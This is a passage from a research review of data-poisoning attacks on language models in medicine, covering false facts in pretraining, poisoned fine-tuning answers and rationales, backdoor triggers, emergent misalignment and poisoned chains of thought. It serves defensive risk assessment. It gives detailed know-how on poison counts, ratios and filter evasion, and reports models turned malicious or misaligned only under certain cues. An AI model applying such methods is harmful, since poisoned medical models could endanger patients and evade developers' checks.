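### Why a false fact may need more than a trigger

Extra clean text can dilute a false claim about aspirin, because a larger corpus contains more correct statements about the drug, but it does little against a rare trigger, which never appears in clean text.

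A simple calculation illustrates why corpus size matters for a false fact but not for a trigger. Suppose a language model repeats a false claim with probability *f*/(*f* + *t*), where *f* is the number of false statements in the corpus and *t* the number of true ones. For a trigger, *t* is zero, so the probability is 1 at any corpus size, provided *f* is large enough for the language model to learn the link. For a fact with 1,000 true statements in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 250 false ones give a probability of 20%. If the corpus grows to 2 trillion tokens and the number of true statements grows with it to 20,000, the same 250 false ones give 1.2%, and the attacker would need 5,000 to get back to 20%.

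Frequency matters in real models too, though they don't reproduce it so exactly. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the corpus strongly predicts whether the model can recall it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, gave models conflicting information and found that they preferred the version that agreed with most of the data, as well as formal text with few spelling mistakes. The preference for the majority version protects well-documented facts, but the preference for formal text helps an attacker whose articles imitate research papers, since one such article may outweigh several correct but carelessly written forum posts.

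A model may also be more likely to learn false statements that are consistent with each other. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes training sets in which every problem appears once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. It argues that training favours the correct answers because random errors are hard to predict, and that this advantage shrinks when the errors follow a rule the model can learn. Misinformation on the web is often contradictory, but an attacker can make 2,000 articles agree with each other.

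The number of correct statements competing with a false claim also varies by topic. The Pile contains little text on individual medicines, so a false claim about a little-used drug may have so little competition that it behaves almost like a trigger. Graf and colleagues make a similar point about languages with little text online, where an attacker's text could more easily make up a high share of the available material. A false claim competes with statements on the same question, not with every mention of the topic. Several of the vaccine prompts used by Alber and colleagues were about dangers or side effects, where the false articles probably competed with fewer correct statements than they would have on vaccines in general.

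### Experiments with false claims and no trigger

Graf and colleagues ran the closest test of whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters more for claims without a trigger. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing a small share of invented comparisons, each favouring one company over a competitor. One of the three pairs was the vaccine makers Pfizer and Moderna. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence when it favoured the attacker's choice. The clean models scored close to 50%, as expected if they favoured neither company.

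They reported their results by poison ratio. Since each model read about 40 tokens per weight, the approximate counts follow, and models of different sizes can be paired by count:

| Model | Poison ratio | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million weights | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million weights | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
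| 709 million weights | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Within each pair the ratio differs tenfold and the effect hardly changes, so the count seems to matter here too. But the web has no dominant answer on which of two vaccine makers to choose, so the result may not hold for aspirin and Reye's syndrome, where nearly every competent source agrees. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would hide some of the dilution.

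Most of this effect disappeared when Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. The two largest models kept less than 15% of it, against about 40% for the smallest. This result is more encouraging than the failed fine-tuning repair by Alber and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in model size, content and measure. Graf and colleagues also tested having a language model rewrite web text before training, as some developers do. The rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but left about two-thirds of the false claims intact, so a paraphrase that would destroy a trigger can leave a false fact in place.

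Tian and Rizoiu studied continued pretraining, in which a developer trains a finished model on more text, often from a specialist field. They added 1,000 statements per country that gave the wrong capital, and compared the resulting models with ones trained on the same sentences with the true capital. Across eight models, the false capital won 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons. The original pretraining data must have contained very many correct statements about the capital of France, yet they gave little protection against a small dataset of false ones added later. A hospital that continues pretraining on its own documents should therefore compare the amount of any poison with the size of that dataset, not with the trillions of tokens used to train the original model.

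The false capital had less influence when the model had to use the fact. In a game where the model's yes-or-no answers determined which city a fixed program picked, training on the false capital raised how often the program picked it by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Other errors also increased, and one model's accuracy in the game fell from 88.1% to 61.7%. Further training on true statements did not fully repair the models. One group of poisoned models then preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons but scored 10.8% in the game, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Clean models given the same extra training scored 88.4%. This result comes from three runs of one model and may not hold generally, but it is a reason to test corrected models on tasks that use the fact.

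The only anatomical test concerned the spleen. A model trained on false statements about the spleen lost about 8 percentage points on a broad examination, but a model trained on true statements lost only 0.2 points less, so almost all of the damage was catastrophic forgetting.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) sets out a more direct way to study competition between true and false statements. It mixes true and false versions of the same fact in continued pretraining and varies the false share from 10% to 100%. Because the corpus contains nothing else, the design measures how the mix of conflicting statements affects a model. It doesn't measure how many false documents an attacker would need on the open web.

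General damage to a model is a separate question, and there the ratio does seem to matter. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures it as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1

Here ε is the share of corrupted training data. Δ follows an approximate power law in ε, so a fixed number of poisoned documents would do less general harm as the corpus grows. This is compatible with the finding that backdoors depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share, because a backdoor is a narrow response that nothing else in the data contradicts, while general quality depends on all of the model's predictions.

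None of these experiments tests a false medical claim against a known number of correct documents while varying the number of poisoned documents separately from their share of the training data. Until one does, an assessor should record both figures and estimate how much correct text exists on the topic. A vendor's argument that its corpus is too large to poison is unsafe to rely on for rare drugs and unusual triggers, but more plausible for facts that thousands of sources repeat.

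### The contrast with editing weights

In 2024, Han and colleagues inserted false biomedical facts into a model by editing 1.1% of its weights instead of poisoning its data, and tested the method on 1,025 such facts. The errors appeared in the model's output, while its performance on other biomedical tasks was preserved. An attacker who uses this method doesn't have to outnumber the true statements in a corpus or get past a filter, and can check the result before distributing the model. But the attacker needs access to the model file, which someone who only publishes false articles doesn't have. A hospital that finds a false fact in a downloaded model should therefore compare the file with the publisher's original before suspecting the pretraining corpus.

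## False answers and triggers in fine-tuning data

A fine-tuning set of 2,000 items is small enough for one person to poison a noticeable share of it, which is far harder to do with a pretraining corpus. The attacker's main difficulty is getting access to the data. An employee who writes or edits items, a vendor that sells question sets, and the publisher of a public set that the hospital adds to its own all have that access, and none of them needs to see the model.

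These attackers control only the items, while the hospital chooses the base model, the amount of clean data and the length of training. Fendley and colleagues' review recorded whether each attacker trained the model or only supplied data. Two of the medical studies below assume the attacker also ran the training, so their success rates probably overstate what a contractor or vendor could achieve.

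### Wrong answers without rationales

Knowledge overwriting is the simplest attack open to a contributor, who only has to make the answers wrong. Xie and colleagues altered 125 fever questions and mixed them with 2,000 correct questions on other subjects, so about 6% of the set was poisoned. They tried four kinds of alteration, one of which replaced the correct option with a random wrong one. In the other three, a language model swapped the diseases, symptoms or organs in each question for others of the same type, making the original answer wrong where possible.

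The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, an open Chinese model with 4 billion weights, on each version of the set and tested it on new exam questions.

| Alteration | Accuracy on fever questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 79.8% | 82.1% |
| Random wrong answer | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| Diseases swapped | 81.4% | 81.5% |
| Symptoms swapped | 80.3% | 81.4% |
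| Organs swapped | 82.0% | 81.5% |

No version lowered accuracy on fever. The largest change, a gain of 2.2 percentage points, amounts to four of the 183 fever questions.

Xie and colleagues call this kind of poisoning "spot-to-spot". A bare answer changes only the link between one question and its answer, while the model's knowledge of fever consists of an enormous number of links from pretraining. Only test questions very similar to a poisoned one would be affected, and medical questions are too varied for many to be that similar. Xie and colleagues conclude that an attacker would need so many poisoned items that an inspection would find them.

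The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. With only 183 questions, it could have missed a real loss of a few points. The wrong answers were also random, so they contained no consistent false rule for the model to learn. The researchers acknowledge that some of the altered questions still contained correct information about fever. They tested only new questions, so the results don't show whether the model would repeat a planted answer when given the same question, which may be all that an attacker with a single target wants.

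Scattered errors in about 6% of the answer key did little measurable damage, which is mildly reassuring for a hospital worried about honest mistakes. Deliberate attacks are more of a concern, because accuracy on fever fell when Xie and colleagues planted the same number of items with false rationales.

### One harmful recommendation, repeated

Yang and colleagues repeatedly planted the same few recommendations. They took 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from critical care patients at a Boston hospital, and had GPT-4 summarise them. They used 1,000 summaries for training and 200 for testing.

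The models had to say whether a patient should have the COVID-19 vaccine, name a diagnosis and medication, and list the tests needed. For each task and patient, the researchers generated an ordinary answer and a harmful one. The harmful answers advised against the vaccine, added ibuprofen and warfarin (which together raise the risk of bleeding), or recommended a fixed list of scans. The researchers fine-tuned each model on either the ordinary or the harmful answers.

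The table shows how often each model made a recommendation after clean and poisoned fine-tuning. MRI is the only scan included as an example, but all four types of scan in the study showed large increases.

| Model | Vaccine | Dangerous drug combination | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 45.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 21.9% → 85.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 46.8% → 98.0% |
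| Llama-2 7B | 95.0% → 1.5% | 1.5% → 91.0% | 23.9% → 90.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 93.5% → 2.0% | 0.5% → 80.1% | 17.9% → 80.6% |
| Llama-2 70B | 86.6% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 80.6% | 18.9% → 83.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 91.5% → 1.5% | 0.5% → 85.1% | 16.4% → 81.1% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 88.6% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 74.1% | 28.4% → 87.1% |

The last MRI figure comes from the preprint, *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024). The journal version gives 7.06%, which is outside its own confidence interval of 82% to 91% and is evidently missing a digit.

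Clean fine-tuning is the right comparison because it also changed the models. Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine to only 8% of patients before fine-tuning and to 86.6% after training on the ordinary answers. Yang and colleagues' attack success rate uses the original model as its baseline, so for this model and task it is calculated from about 16 patients.

The poisoned models behaved similarly on patient summaries from published case reports, which they had not seen in training. Among the newer models, Llama-3.3 70B was more susceptible than the Llama-2 models, and GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4.

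### Whether the poisoned model needs a malicious instruction

Yang and colleagues used malicious instructions only to generate harmful answers, which they then paired with ordinary prompts for fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues placed the study near the backdoors because of those instructions, but the poisoned models give harmful advice in reply to ordinary questions, so the attack isn't a backdoor. A hospital that scanned the training set for malicious instructions would find none.

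The advice does depend partly on how the question is worded, however, since paraphrasing it weakened the effect, especially in GPT-4o.

### How the effect grows with the share of poison

Yang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of ordinary and harmful answers. Raising the share of harmful answers led to more harmful recommendations on every task. The effect kept growing with that share for the vaccine and for ultrasound, but levelled off at about 75% for CT scans and X-rays. Llama-2 7B and Llama-2 70B had similar curves, so the larger model was not clearly more resistant.

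The training set seems to have stayed at 1,000 items throughout. If so, a 75% share means 750 poisoned items, and the curves don't show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned items or on their share. The rates in the table appear to come from training on harmful answers alone. That fits the attacker Yang and colleagues had in mind, who fine-tunes a model and distributes the altered weights. A hospital that downloads a finished medical model is exposed to this attacker. If a contractor supplies 5% of a hospital's own training set, the poisoned share falls at the low end of the curves, where the effect is much smaller.

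### Why the two results are compatible

The difference in poison share, about 6% against 100%, could explain much of the gap between the two studies' results. What the models had to learn also differed. In the vaccine task, every harmful answer reached the same conclusion whatever the patient's condition, so a model could fit all 1,000 by learning to give that conclusion. The test then used the same question with new patients. Xie and colleagues planted 125 unrelated errors and tested the model on other facts about fever.

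Whether the false answers include a justification may also matter. Yang and colleagues' vaccine answers gave a medical justification, so they did more than overwrite knowledge. But the drug task asked only for a short diagnosis and medication, and the poisoned GPT-4o still recommended the dangerous combination in 60.2% of cases. A model can apparently learn a repeated recommendation with little supporting argument.

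Neither study shows how much each difference contributes. A direct test would plant one recommendation 125 times, worded differently for different patients, among 2,000 correct items. This would resemble the hypothetical attack in which a contractor plants 100 items recommending aspirin for feverish children. The failure of knowledge overwriting is weak evidence that such an attack would fail.

### Two early studies of triggers and planted words

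In *BadCLM*, the best-known medical example of a backdoor, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four BERT-type models, an older kind of language model that classifies text instead of writing it. The models used clinical notes from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. In some of the training notes, the team inserted a short string of letters and reversed the recorded outcome.

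When the string was present, the models gave the attacker's chosen prediction in 88% to 91% of cases. Without it, they performed about as well as clean models on the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. The AUC changed by no more than 0.01 in three models and rose from 0.83 to 0.86 in the fourth.

Lyu and colleagues tested the attack in both directions with one model and reported a success rate of 90.3% each time, but the result for turning "survival" into "death" is stronger evidence that the trigger works. Of the 3,107 test cases, 88.4% were survivors, so a model that always predicted survival would be 88.4% accurate. The backdoored models reached only about 89%, so they may have missed many deaths even without the trigger, and those misses would count as successes for the attack that turns "death" into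 "survival". In the other direction, an accuracy of 89.1% means that the model wrongly predicted death for at most 12% of survivors when the trigger was absent. The rise from 12% or less to 90.3% must be due almost entirely to the trigger.

A data vendor couldn't have carried out this attack, because Lyu and colleagues changed the training objective as well as the data. They considered ordinary training on poisoned notes insufficient and wanted chosen parts of the model to concentrate on the trigger. Souly and colleagues later planted triggers in fine-tuning through the data alone, though not in a medical task, so control of the training no longer looks necessary.

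Xie and colleagues argue that reviewers can find such backdoors by scanning a dataset for odd, repeated strings. These strings are probably harder to spot in hospital notes than in examination questions, because clinicians use so many two-letter abbreviations.

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (Das, Tariq and colleagues, 2024) uses "trigger words" to mean the wrong treatment that the attacker wants in the answer, such as mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during chemotherapy, in place of a painkiller. The user's question contains no special cue, so by the definitions used here, the attack plants false knowledge through the fine-tuning set and isn't a backdoor.

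The researchers attacked BioGPT, a small biomedical model, both in its original form and after training on 65,000 de-identified notes about breast cancer from the Mayo Clinic. They used an older OpenAI model to write the poisoned answers and tested the poisoned models on 44 questions about treatment and side effects. The planted words appeared far more often in these models' answers than in those of clean models. In one example, a poisoned model recommended mesna for diarrhoea and gave a plausible but false explanation of how it would help.

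Das and colleagues seem to have chosen the wrong treatments question by question for the test set. If the training items covered the same questions, the attack's success is consistent with Xie and colleagues' explanation that knowledge overwriting can work when the test closely resembles the poison. The poisoned models' answers had a perplexity of 22 to 24, compared with 39 to 48 for the clean BioGPT models, so they read as more natural text and their fluency did not reveal the poisoning. The study also includes an attack that edits the model's weights directly, which is not data poisoning.

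### Bad medical advice and behaviour outside medicine

Poisoned medical data can also change how a model behaves on other subjects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it at OpenAI using bad advice in several fields, including health (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

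For each field, the OpenAI team generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o models fine-tuned on wrong health advice expressed malicious intent or recommended illegal or unethical acts, while models fine-tuned on correct advice did not. Averaged across the fields, subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. About ten of the 44 test prompts concerned health, so the score partly measures medical behaviour. The others covered topics such as quick ways to make money and what the model would do as ruler of the world.

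Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to characters that a model learns to imitate in pretraining, some of them malicious or sarcastic. Strengthening such a character is an easy way for the model to fit thousands of items of bad advice, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. They found that an internal feature linked to a toxic character was more active in the fine-tuned models, and that suppressing it reduced the misalignment.

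In sets of 6,000 health items, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were subtly wrong, whereas with insecure code it took 75%. At 5%, or 300 items, the test showed no misalignment, although the internal feature was already more active.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 5,900 items of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on only a random 5% of the items, about 295, produced at least as much misalignment. About 300 bad items may therefore be enough when they are the entire dataset, but not when they are mixed with 5,700 correct ones. The two experiments used different models, subjects and scoring, so the comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that dilution matters. When Paulo and colleagues removed the 20% of items that contributed most to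 the misalignment, the rate fell only from 45% to about 40%.

Some models are more susceptible than others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found consistent emergent misalignment from insecure code in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Medical data seems to have a stronger effect. The paper cites misalignment rates from Chua and colleagues of about 42% in a 32-billion-weight model fine-tuned on medical data and 0% to 9% in an 8-billion-weight one. In the paper's own medical experiments, susceptibility was also strongly correlated with model size. Starting with a well-behaved model does not prevent misalignment, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Its four models had received different pretraining meant to influence their alignment, and all of them became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

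*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that putting the same bad medical advice in a different prompt format can change how much misalignment it causes. Results from chat-style advice may therefore not carry over to exam questions like those of Xie and colleagues.

Mixing in ordinary data can reduce the visible misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed equal parts bad medical advice and general conversations, and found negligible misalignment in two models with 8 and 9 billion weights. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows how such a result can mislead. It fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes, 10% to 30% of which were harmful. Misalignment was suppressed on general questions but appeared when the prompt contained cues related to the harmful recipes. If medical data works the same way, a poisoned assistant could pass a test made of general questions and still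 misbehave on the clinical questions it will mostly receive.

Repairs that target broad misbehaviour may leave the original poison in place. Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid emergent misalignment in most cases by stopping training early, but by then the models had largely learned to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated misalignment in a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it for 35 steps on correct health advice, but it remained more likely to write insecure code than a model repaired with correct code. By analogy, a hospital that repairs a poisoned assistant with general-purpose data could remove the alarming answers about crime and power while the model still recommends aspirin for children.

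## False reasoning in fine-tuning data

Rationale poisoning gives each wrong answer a false explanation. For example, an attacker supplying fine-tuning items on childhood fever would write, or have a language model write, an argument that leads from the question to the wrong option.

The attacker needs only the ability to add or edit items, as with any fine-tuning set. There is no trigger, so a search for odd strings finds nothing. Xie and colleagues wanted the model to do worse on fever as a whole, rather than to plant one recommendation, and did not care which wrong answers it gave. They judged stealth by the number and share of poisoned items and by accuracy on other topics, and did not have a clinician read the items. In their main test, 125 of the 1,425 items were poisoned. A random sample of 50 would contain at least one poisoned item about 99% of the time, and four or five on average.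 Whether someone reading such a sample would detect the attack therefore depends on whether they recognise a false argument.

### Rationales written by other models

The attacker may not need to deal with the hospital, because models write many of the rationales that medical developers use. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning on worked reasoning as a primary way to teach a model structured medical analysis. *MedGuideX* (2026) says this reasoning usually comes from a model's own filtered solutions or from rationales written by a stronger model, often called the teacher. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the teacher's text is attractive because clinicians who can check individual steps are scarce. Whoever controls the teacher, its instructions or the stored output can therefore alter the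 fine-tuning set.

Xie and colleagues made two sets of poisoned data, and a filter that checks final answers against a key would work on only one of them. For fever, they had GLM-4.6 write new questions together with wrong answers and false rationales, so no official key existed. For inflammation, they attached wrong answers to existing MedQA questions, and a comparison with the official answers should expose nearly all of them.

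The filter also misses faults that nobody planted. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared rationales from a teacher model that had seen the answer with rationales from one that had not. Training on rationales from the teacher that had seen the answer lowered scores on MATH-500, a mathematics test, by 16.2 percentage points, because many of them stated the known answer early instead of deriving it.

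### The fever experiment

Xie and colleagues generated rationales at three depths, averaging about 39, 299 and 1,976 Chinese characters. They used the shortest in their main tests because longer ones damaged the model even when correct. Each correct question appeared with up to five different write-ups, so the 1,300 correct items covered roughly 260 questions, none of them about fever. A script could have detected that the correct items had five answer options while the newly written fever items had four.

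After fine-tuning on this set, Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell from 79.8% to 71.6% on fever questions and from 82.1% to 78.9% on the others. Xie and colleagues conclude that a small number of false rationales can damage a model's performance on a chosen topic while leaving its performance on other topics mostly intact.

The fall on fever is 15 of 183 questions. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, that is 1.8 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both models answered the same questions, so a paired test might be more sensitive, but it would need results for each question, which the paper does not give. The researchers sampled the answers with some randomness and report no repeat runs.

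The smaller fall on other topics, 3.2 points, is better established, at about 3.3 standard errors, because there were 3,243 of those questions. The test of a targeted attack is the extra damage on fever, which was 5.0 points (8.2 minus 3.2), or only about 1.1 standard errors. The run is therefore good evidence that the training harmed the model, but weak evidence that it harmed answers about fever more than others.

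### Count and ratio

Xie and colleagues then varied the numbers of poisoned and correct items. The last column of the table is the fall on fever minus the fall on other topics, so a positive figure means a larger fall on fever.

| Poisoned + correct items | Poison ratio | Fever accuracy | Other accuracy | Extra fall on fever (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 79.8% | 82.1% | – |
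| 63 + 1,300 | 4.6% | 77.6% | 80.0% | 0.1 |
| 125 + 1,300 | 8.8% | 71.6% | 78.9% | 5.0 |
| 250 + 1,300 | 16.1% | 73.2% | 74.2% | −1.3 |
| 500 + 1,300 | 27.8% | 66.1% | 71.1% | 2.7 |
| 63 + 650 | 8.8% | 77.1% | 78.3% | −1.1 |
| 125 + 2,600 | 4.6% | 78.7% | 80.8% | −0.2 |
| 250 + 2,600 | 8.8% | 72.7% | 76.7% | 1.7 |

Xie and colleagues infer that the attack needs both a minimum count and a minimum ratio. At a ratio of 8.8%, 125 items clearly lowered fever accuracy but 63 did not, so the count matters. The same 125 items had almost no effect among 2,600 correct ones, and doubling them to 250 restored the effect, so the ratio matters too. The backdoors of Souly and colleagues behave differently, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the correct medical knowledge that false rationales have to compete with.

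The explanation is plausible, but the thresholds are uncertain. The 125-item and 63-item runs at 8.8% differ by ten fever questions, or 1.2 standard errors. The two 125-item runs differ by 13 questions, or 1.6 standard errors. The larger correct set also included rationales of ordinary length, because the researchers did not have enough short ones. If the poisoned rationales stayed short, they made up 4.6% of the items in the 125 + 2,600 run but only about 1% of the rationale text. The extra text may have diluted the poison as much as the extra items did.

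The evidence that poisoning lowers fever accuracy is stronger across the runs together than in any single run. Fever accuracy was between 66% and 73% in all four runs with at least 125 poisoned items and a poisoning ratio of at least 8.8%. The evidence that the harm is limited to fever is weaker. In the run with 250 poisoned items among 1,300 correct ones, accuracy fell by 6.6 points on fever and 7.9 points on other topics, so an evaluation of general medical accuracy would have caught that model.

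### Correct fever items in the same set

A real fine-tuning set would seldom leave out fever altogether, so the researchers tested whether correct items about fever protect the model. They replaced some of the 1,300 correct items with correct ones about fever and kept the 125 poisoned items.

| Correct fever items | Fever accuracy | Other accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.6% | 78.9% |
| 50 | 70.5% | 78.7% |
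| 100 | 72.7% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 74.3% | 80.3% |
| 200 | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| 400 | 75.4% | 80.0% |

Fever accuracy generally rises down the table, which fits the claim that correct items offset the poison. But the gain from the first row to the last is seven questions, less than one standard error. The last row is also puzzling, because the paper's description of the method mentions only 300 correct fever items at each depth.

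According to the paper's abstract, the attack works as long as the dataset contains no correct samples on the same subject. The paper's figures suggest that it can also work when some are present. With 100 correct fever items in the set, accuracy on fever was still 7.1 points below the original model's. About 6.4% of the MedQA training questions mention fever, so 1,300 items drawn at random would include only about 83. Ordinary coverage of a topic may therefore not protect a hospital.

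### Inflammation and a smaller model

The test set contains 577 questions about inflammation, which makes that topic a stronger test than fever. GLM-4.6 kept repeating itself when asked for new inflammation questions, so the researchers switched to GLM-4.7 and existing exam questions. They also repeated the fever experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model less than half the size. Every poisoned run below also used 1,300 correct items.

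| Topic and model | Poisoned items | Accuracy on the topic | Other accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflammation, 4B | None (original model) | 87.0% | 80.9% |
| | 63 | 84.2% | 79.8% |
| | 125 | 84.2% | 79.2% |
| | 250 | 80.6% | 77.4% |
| | 500 | 78.5% | 74.9% |
| Fever, 1.7B | None (original model) | 65.6% | 62.1% |
| | 125 | 66.1% | 63.4% |
| | 250 | 66.1% | 62.6% |
| | 500 | 65.6% | 61.8% |

With 250 poisoned items, accuracy on inflammation fell by 6.4 points, about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In all four runs, accuracy also fell more on inflammation than on the other topics, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points. This is the most consistent sign of targeting in the paper, though the largest gap is again only about 1.2 standard errors.

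The attack on inflammation needed more poisoned items, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the model's better grasp of the topic. They also changed how they made the poison, which could have contributed, so comparing the two topics does not isolate the effect of prior knowledge on the number of items needed.

The smaller model showed no damage even when more than a quarter of its training items contained false rationales. Xie and colleagues argue that it had too little medical knowledge to lose much, and that the correct information in the set made up for the poison. But the model scored 65.6% on five-option questions, far above the 20% expected from guessing, so it had substantial knowledge to lose. Their result does show that a dataset that leaves a small model unharmed may still harm a larger one.

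### Forgetting as a rival explanation

Catastrophic forgetting could cause much of this damage without any poison. Xie and colleagues measured it by fine-tuning the 4B model only on correct items, none of them about fever. The second group below used 2,000 different questions, each with one rationale of ordinary length. They ran this group on different graphics processors, so the original model has two baselines.

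| Training items | Fever accuracy | Other accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (first baseline) | 79.8% | 82.1% |
| 1,300 correct, short rationales | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| 1,300 correct, ordinary rationales | 75.4% | 78.6% |
| 1,300 correct, long rationales | 68.9% | 73.2% |
| None (second baseline) | 77.6% | 80.2% |
| 2,000 correct | 73.2% | 72.7% |
| 2,000 correct + 55 poisoned | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| 2,000 correct + 115 poisoned | 68.9% | 70.7% |

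Training on long, correct rationales about other subjects reduced accuracy on fever questions to 68.9%, lower than the 71.6% in the main poisoning run. Long rationales can therefore lower a model's accuracy on a topic by ten points without any attack.

Tian and Rizoiu separate the two causes with a simple sum:

Acc(poisoned) − Acc(original) = [Acc(truthful) − Acc(original)] + [Acc(poisoned) − Acc(truthful)]

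The first bracket is the change that truthful training also causes, and the second is the change that the falsehood adds. In the main fever experiment, the correct items account for 0.6 points of the 8.2-point fall, and adding the poison accounts for the other 7.6. On other topics, the correct items account for 1.0 of the 3.2 points and the poison for 2.2. Forgetting caused by the 1,300 correct items is therefore a poor explanation for the result.

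Those figures still aren't a matched comparison, because the truthful model was trained on 1,300 items and the poisoned one on 1,425. Adding 125 new four-option questions about fever might disturb the model's knowledge of fever even if every answer were right. Tian and Rizoiu avoided this problem by matching their true and false statements in number, position and wording.

In the second group, 115 poisoned items lowered fever accuracy by a further 4.3 points, about as much as the 2,000 correct items had lowered it. Xie and colleagues count this as a seventeen-fold gain in efficiency, but that multiple is unreliable because the further drop is eight questions, or 0.9 standard errors. Poisoned items made up 5.4% of that set, which also casts doubt on any fixed minimum ratio between 4.6% and 8.8%.

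### Whether the rationale does the damage

Xie and colleagues attribute the harm to the rationales because knowledge overwriting left fever accuracy intact. But overwriting used altered exam questions at a ratio of 5.9%, while the main rationale test used newly written questions at 8.8%. False rationales also had almost no effect when they made up only 4.6% of the items, and nobody has tested overwriting at 8.8%.

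The correct items also differed, with rationales in one experiment and none in the other. That difference alone can change a model's accuracy. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports that training on rationales helps considerably with some difficult tasks, but helps less with simpler ones or even interferes with them. A fair test would keep the questions, wrong answers and ratio the same and vary only whether the poisoned items include explanations.

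The researchers also did not observe corrupted reasoning directly. They turned off the model's thinking mode, told it to give its chosen option first and scored the first letter, so any explanation came after the choice and was not scored. The poison may have changed how the model reasons internally about fever, or it may have made certain options more likely without changing its reasoning.

Reading the explanations would help only partly. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) altered the written reasoning of medical models and found that it did not reliably determine their answers. Models can also write false explanations without having been trained on false rationales. In *Layer of Truth*, models that had learned false facts in continued pretraining wrote logical-looking explanations for them. A reader therefore cannot tell from a fluent false argument in a model's output whether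 the attacker planted false arguments or only false facts.

### Wrong reasoning that does little harm

The strongest reason to doubt that false reasoning generally ruins a model comes from mathematics. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems. They sorted the 48,000 solutions by final answer into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect ones. They then fine-tuned several models, including Qwen3-4B-Base, on only the correct solutions or only the incorrect ones.

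Models trained on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on the training problems rose from about 13% to 34.6%, although every solution it had seen for them ended in a wrong answer. Training on correct solutions raised it to 36.4%. Yu and colleagues conclude that such training mainly teaches a model how to approach problems, such as by breaking them into parts, and that scattered errors do not prevent it from learning this. *Shape of Thought* (2025) similarly found that model-written reasoning with wrong final answers could train a model better than correct human-written reasoning.

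These errors were accidental and had no common aim. The solutions averaged 1,337 tokens, so much of a failed solution could still be sound, whereas a false medical rationale of 39 characters contains little besides the false claim. The mathematics models could also gain a new skill, while Xie and colleagues' model already scored about 80%, so fine-tuning could mostly damage what it had already learned. The two findings are compatible if the effect of errors depends on how consistently they point in the same direction and how much sound reasoning surrounds them.

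### Poisoned thoughts before a correct answer

Many newer models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives an attacker more text to alter and the model more chances to recover. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, tested this on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. They left the questions and final answers correct and changed only the reasoning, so that it drifted from one mathematical problem to another. They split the attack across training examples that each taught one link in a chain of four problems, and mixed these with 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples.

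With 60 poisoned items, 10.25% of the model's chains of thought on the chosen problems ended on the wrong problem, as did 3.25% of its final answers. With 210 items, or 17.4% of the set, these shares rose to 63.75% and 14%. Chains that followed all three links appeared in at most 3% of the relevant tests. Adding an unusual string of characters to the training answers raised the share of poisoned answers to 19.25%.

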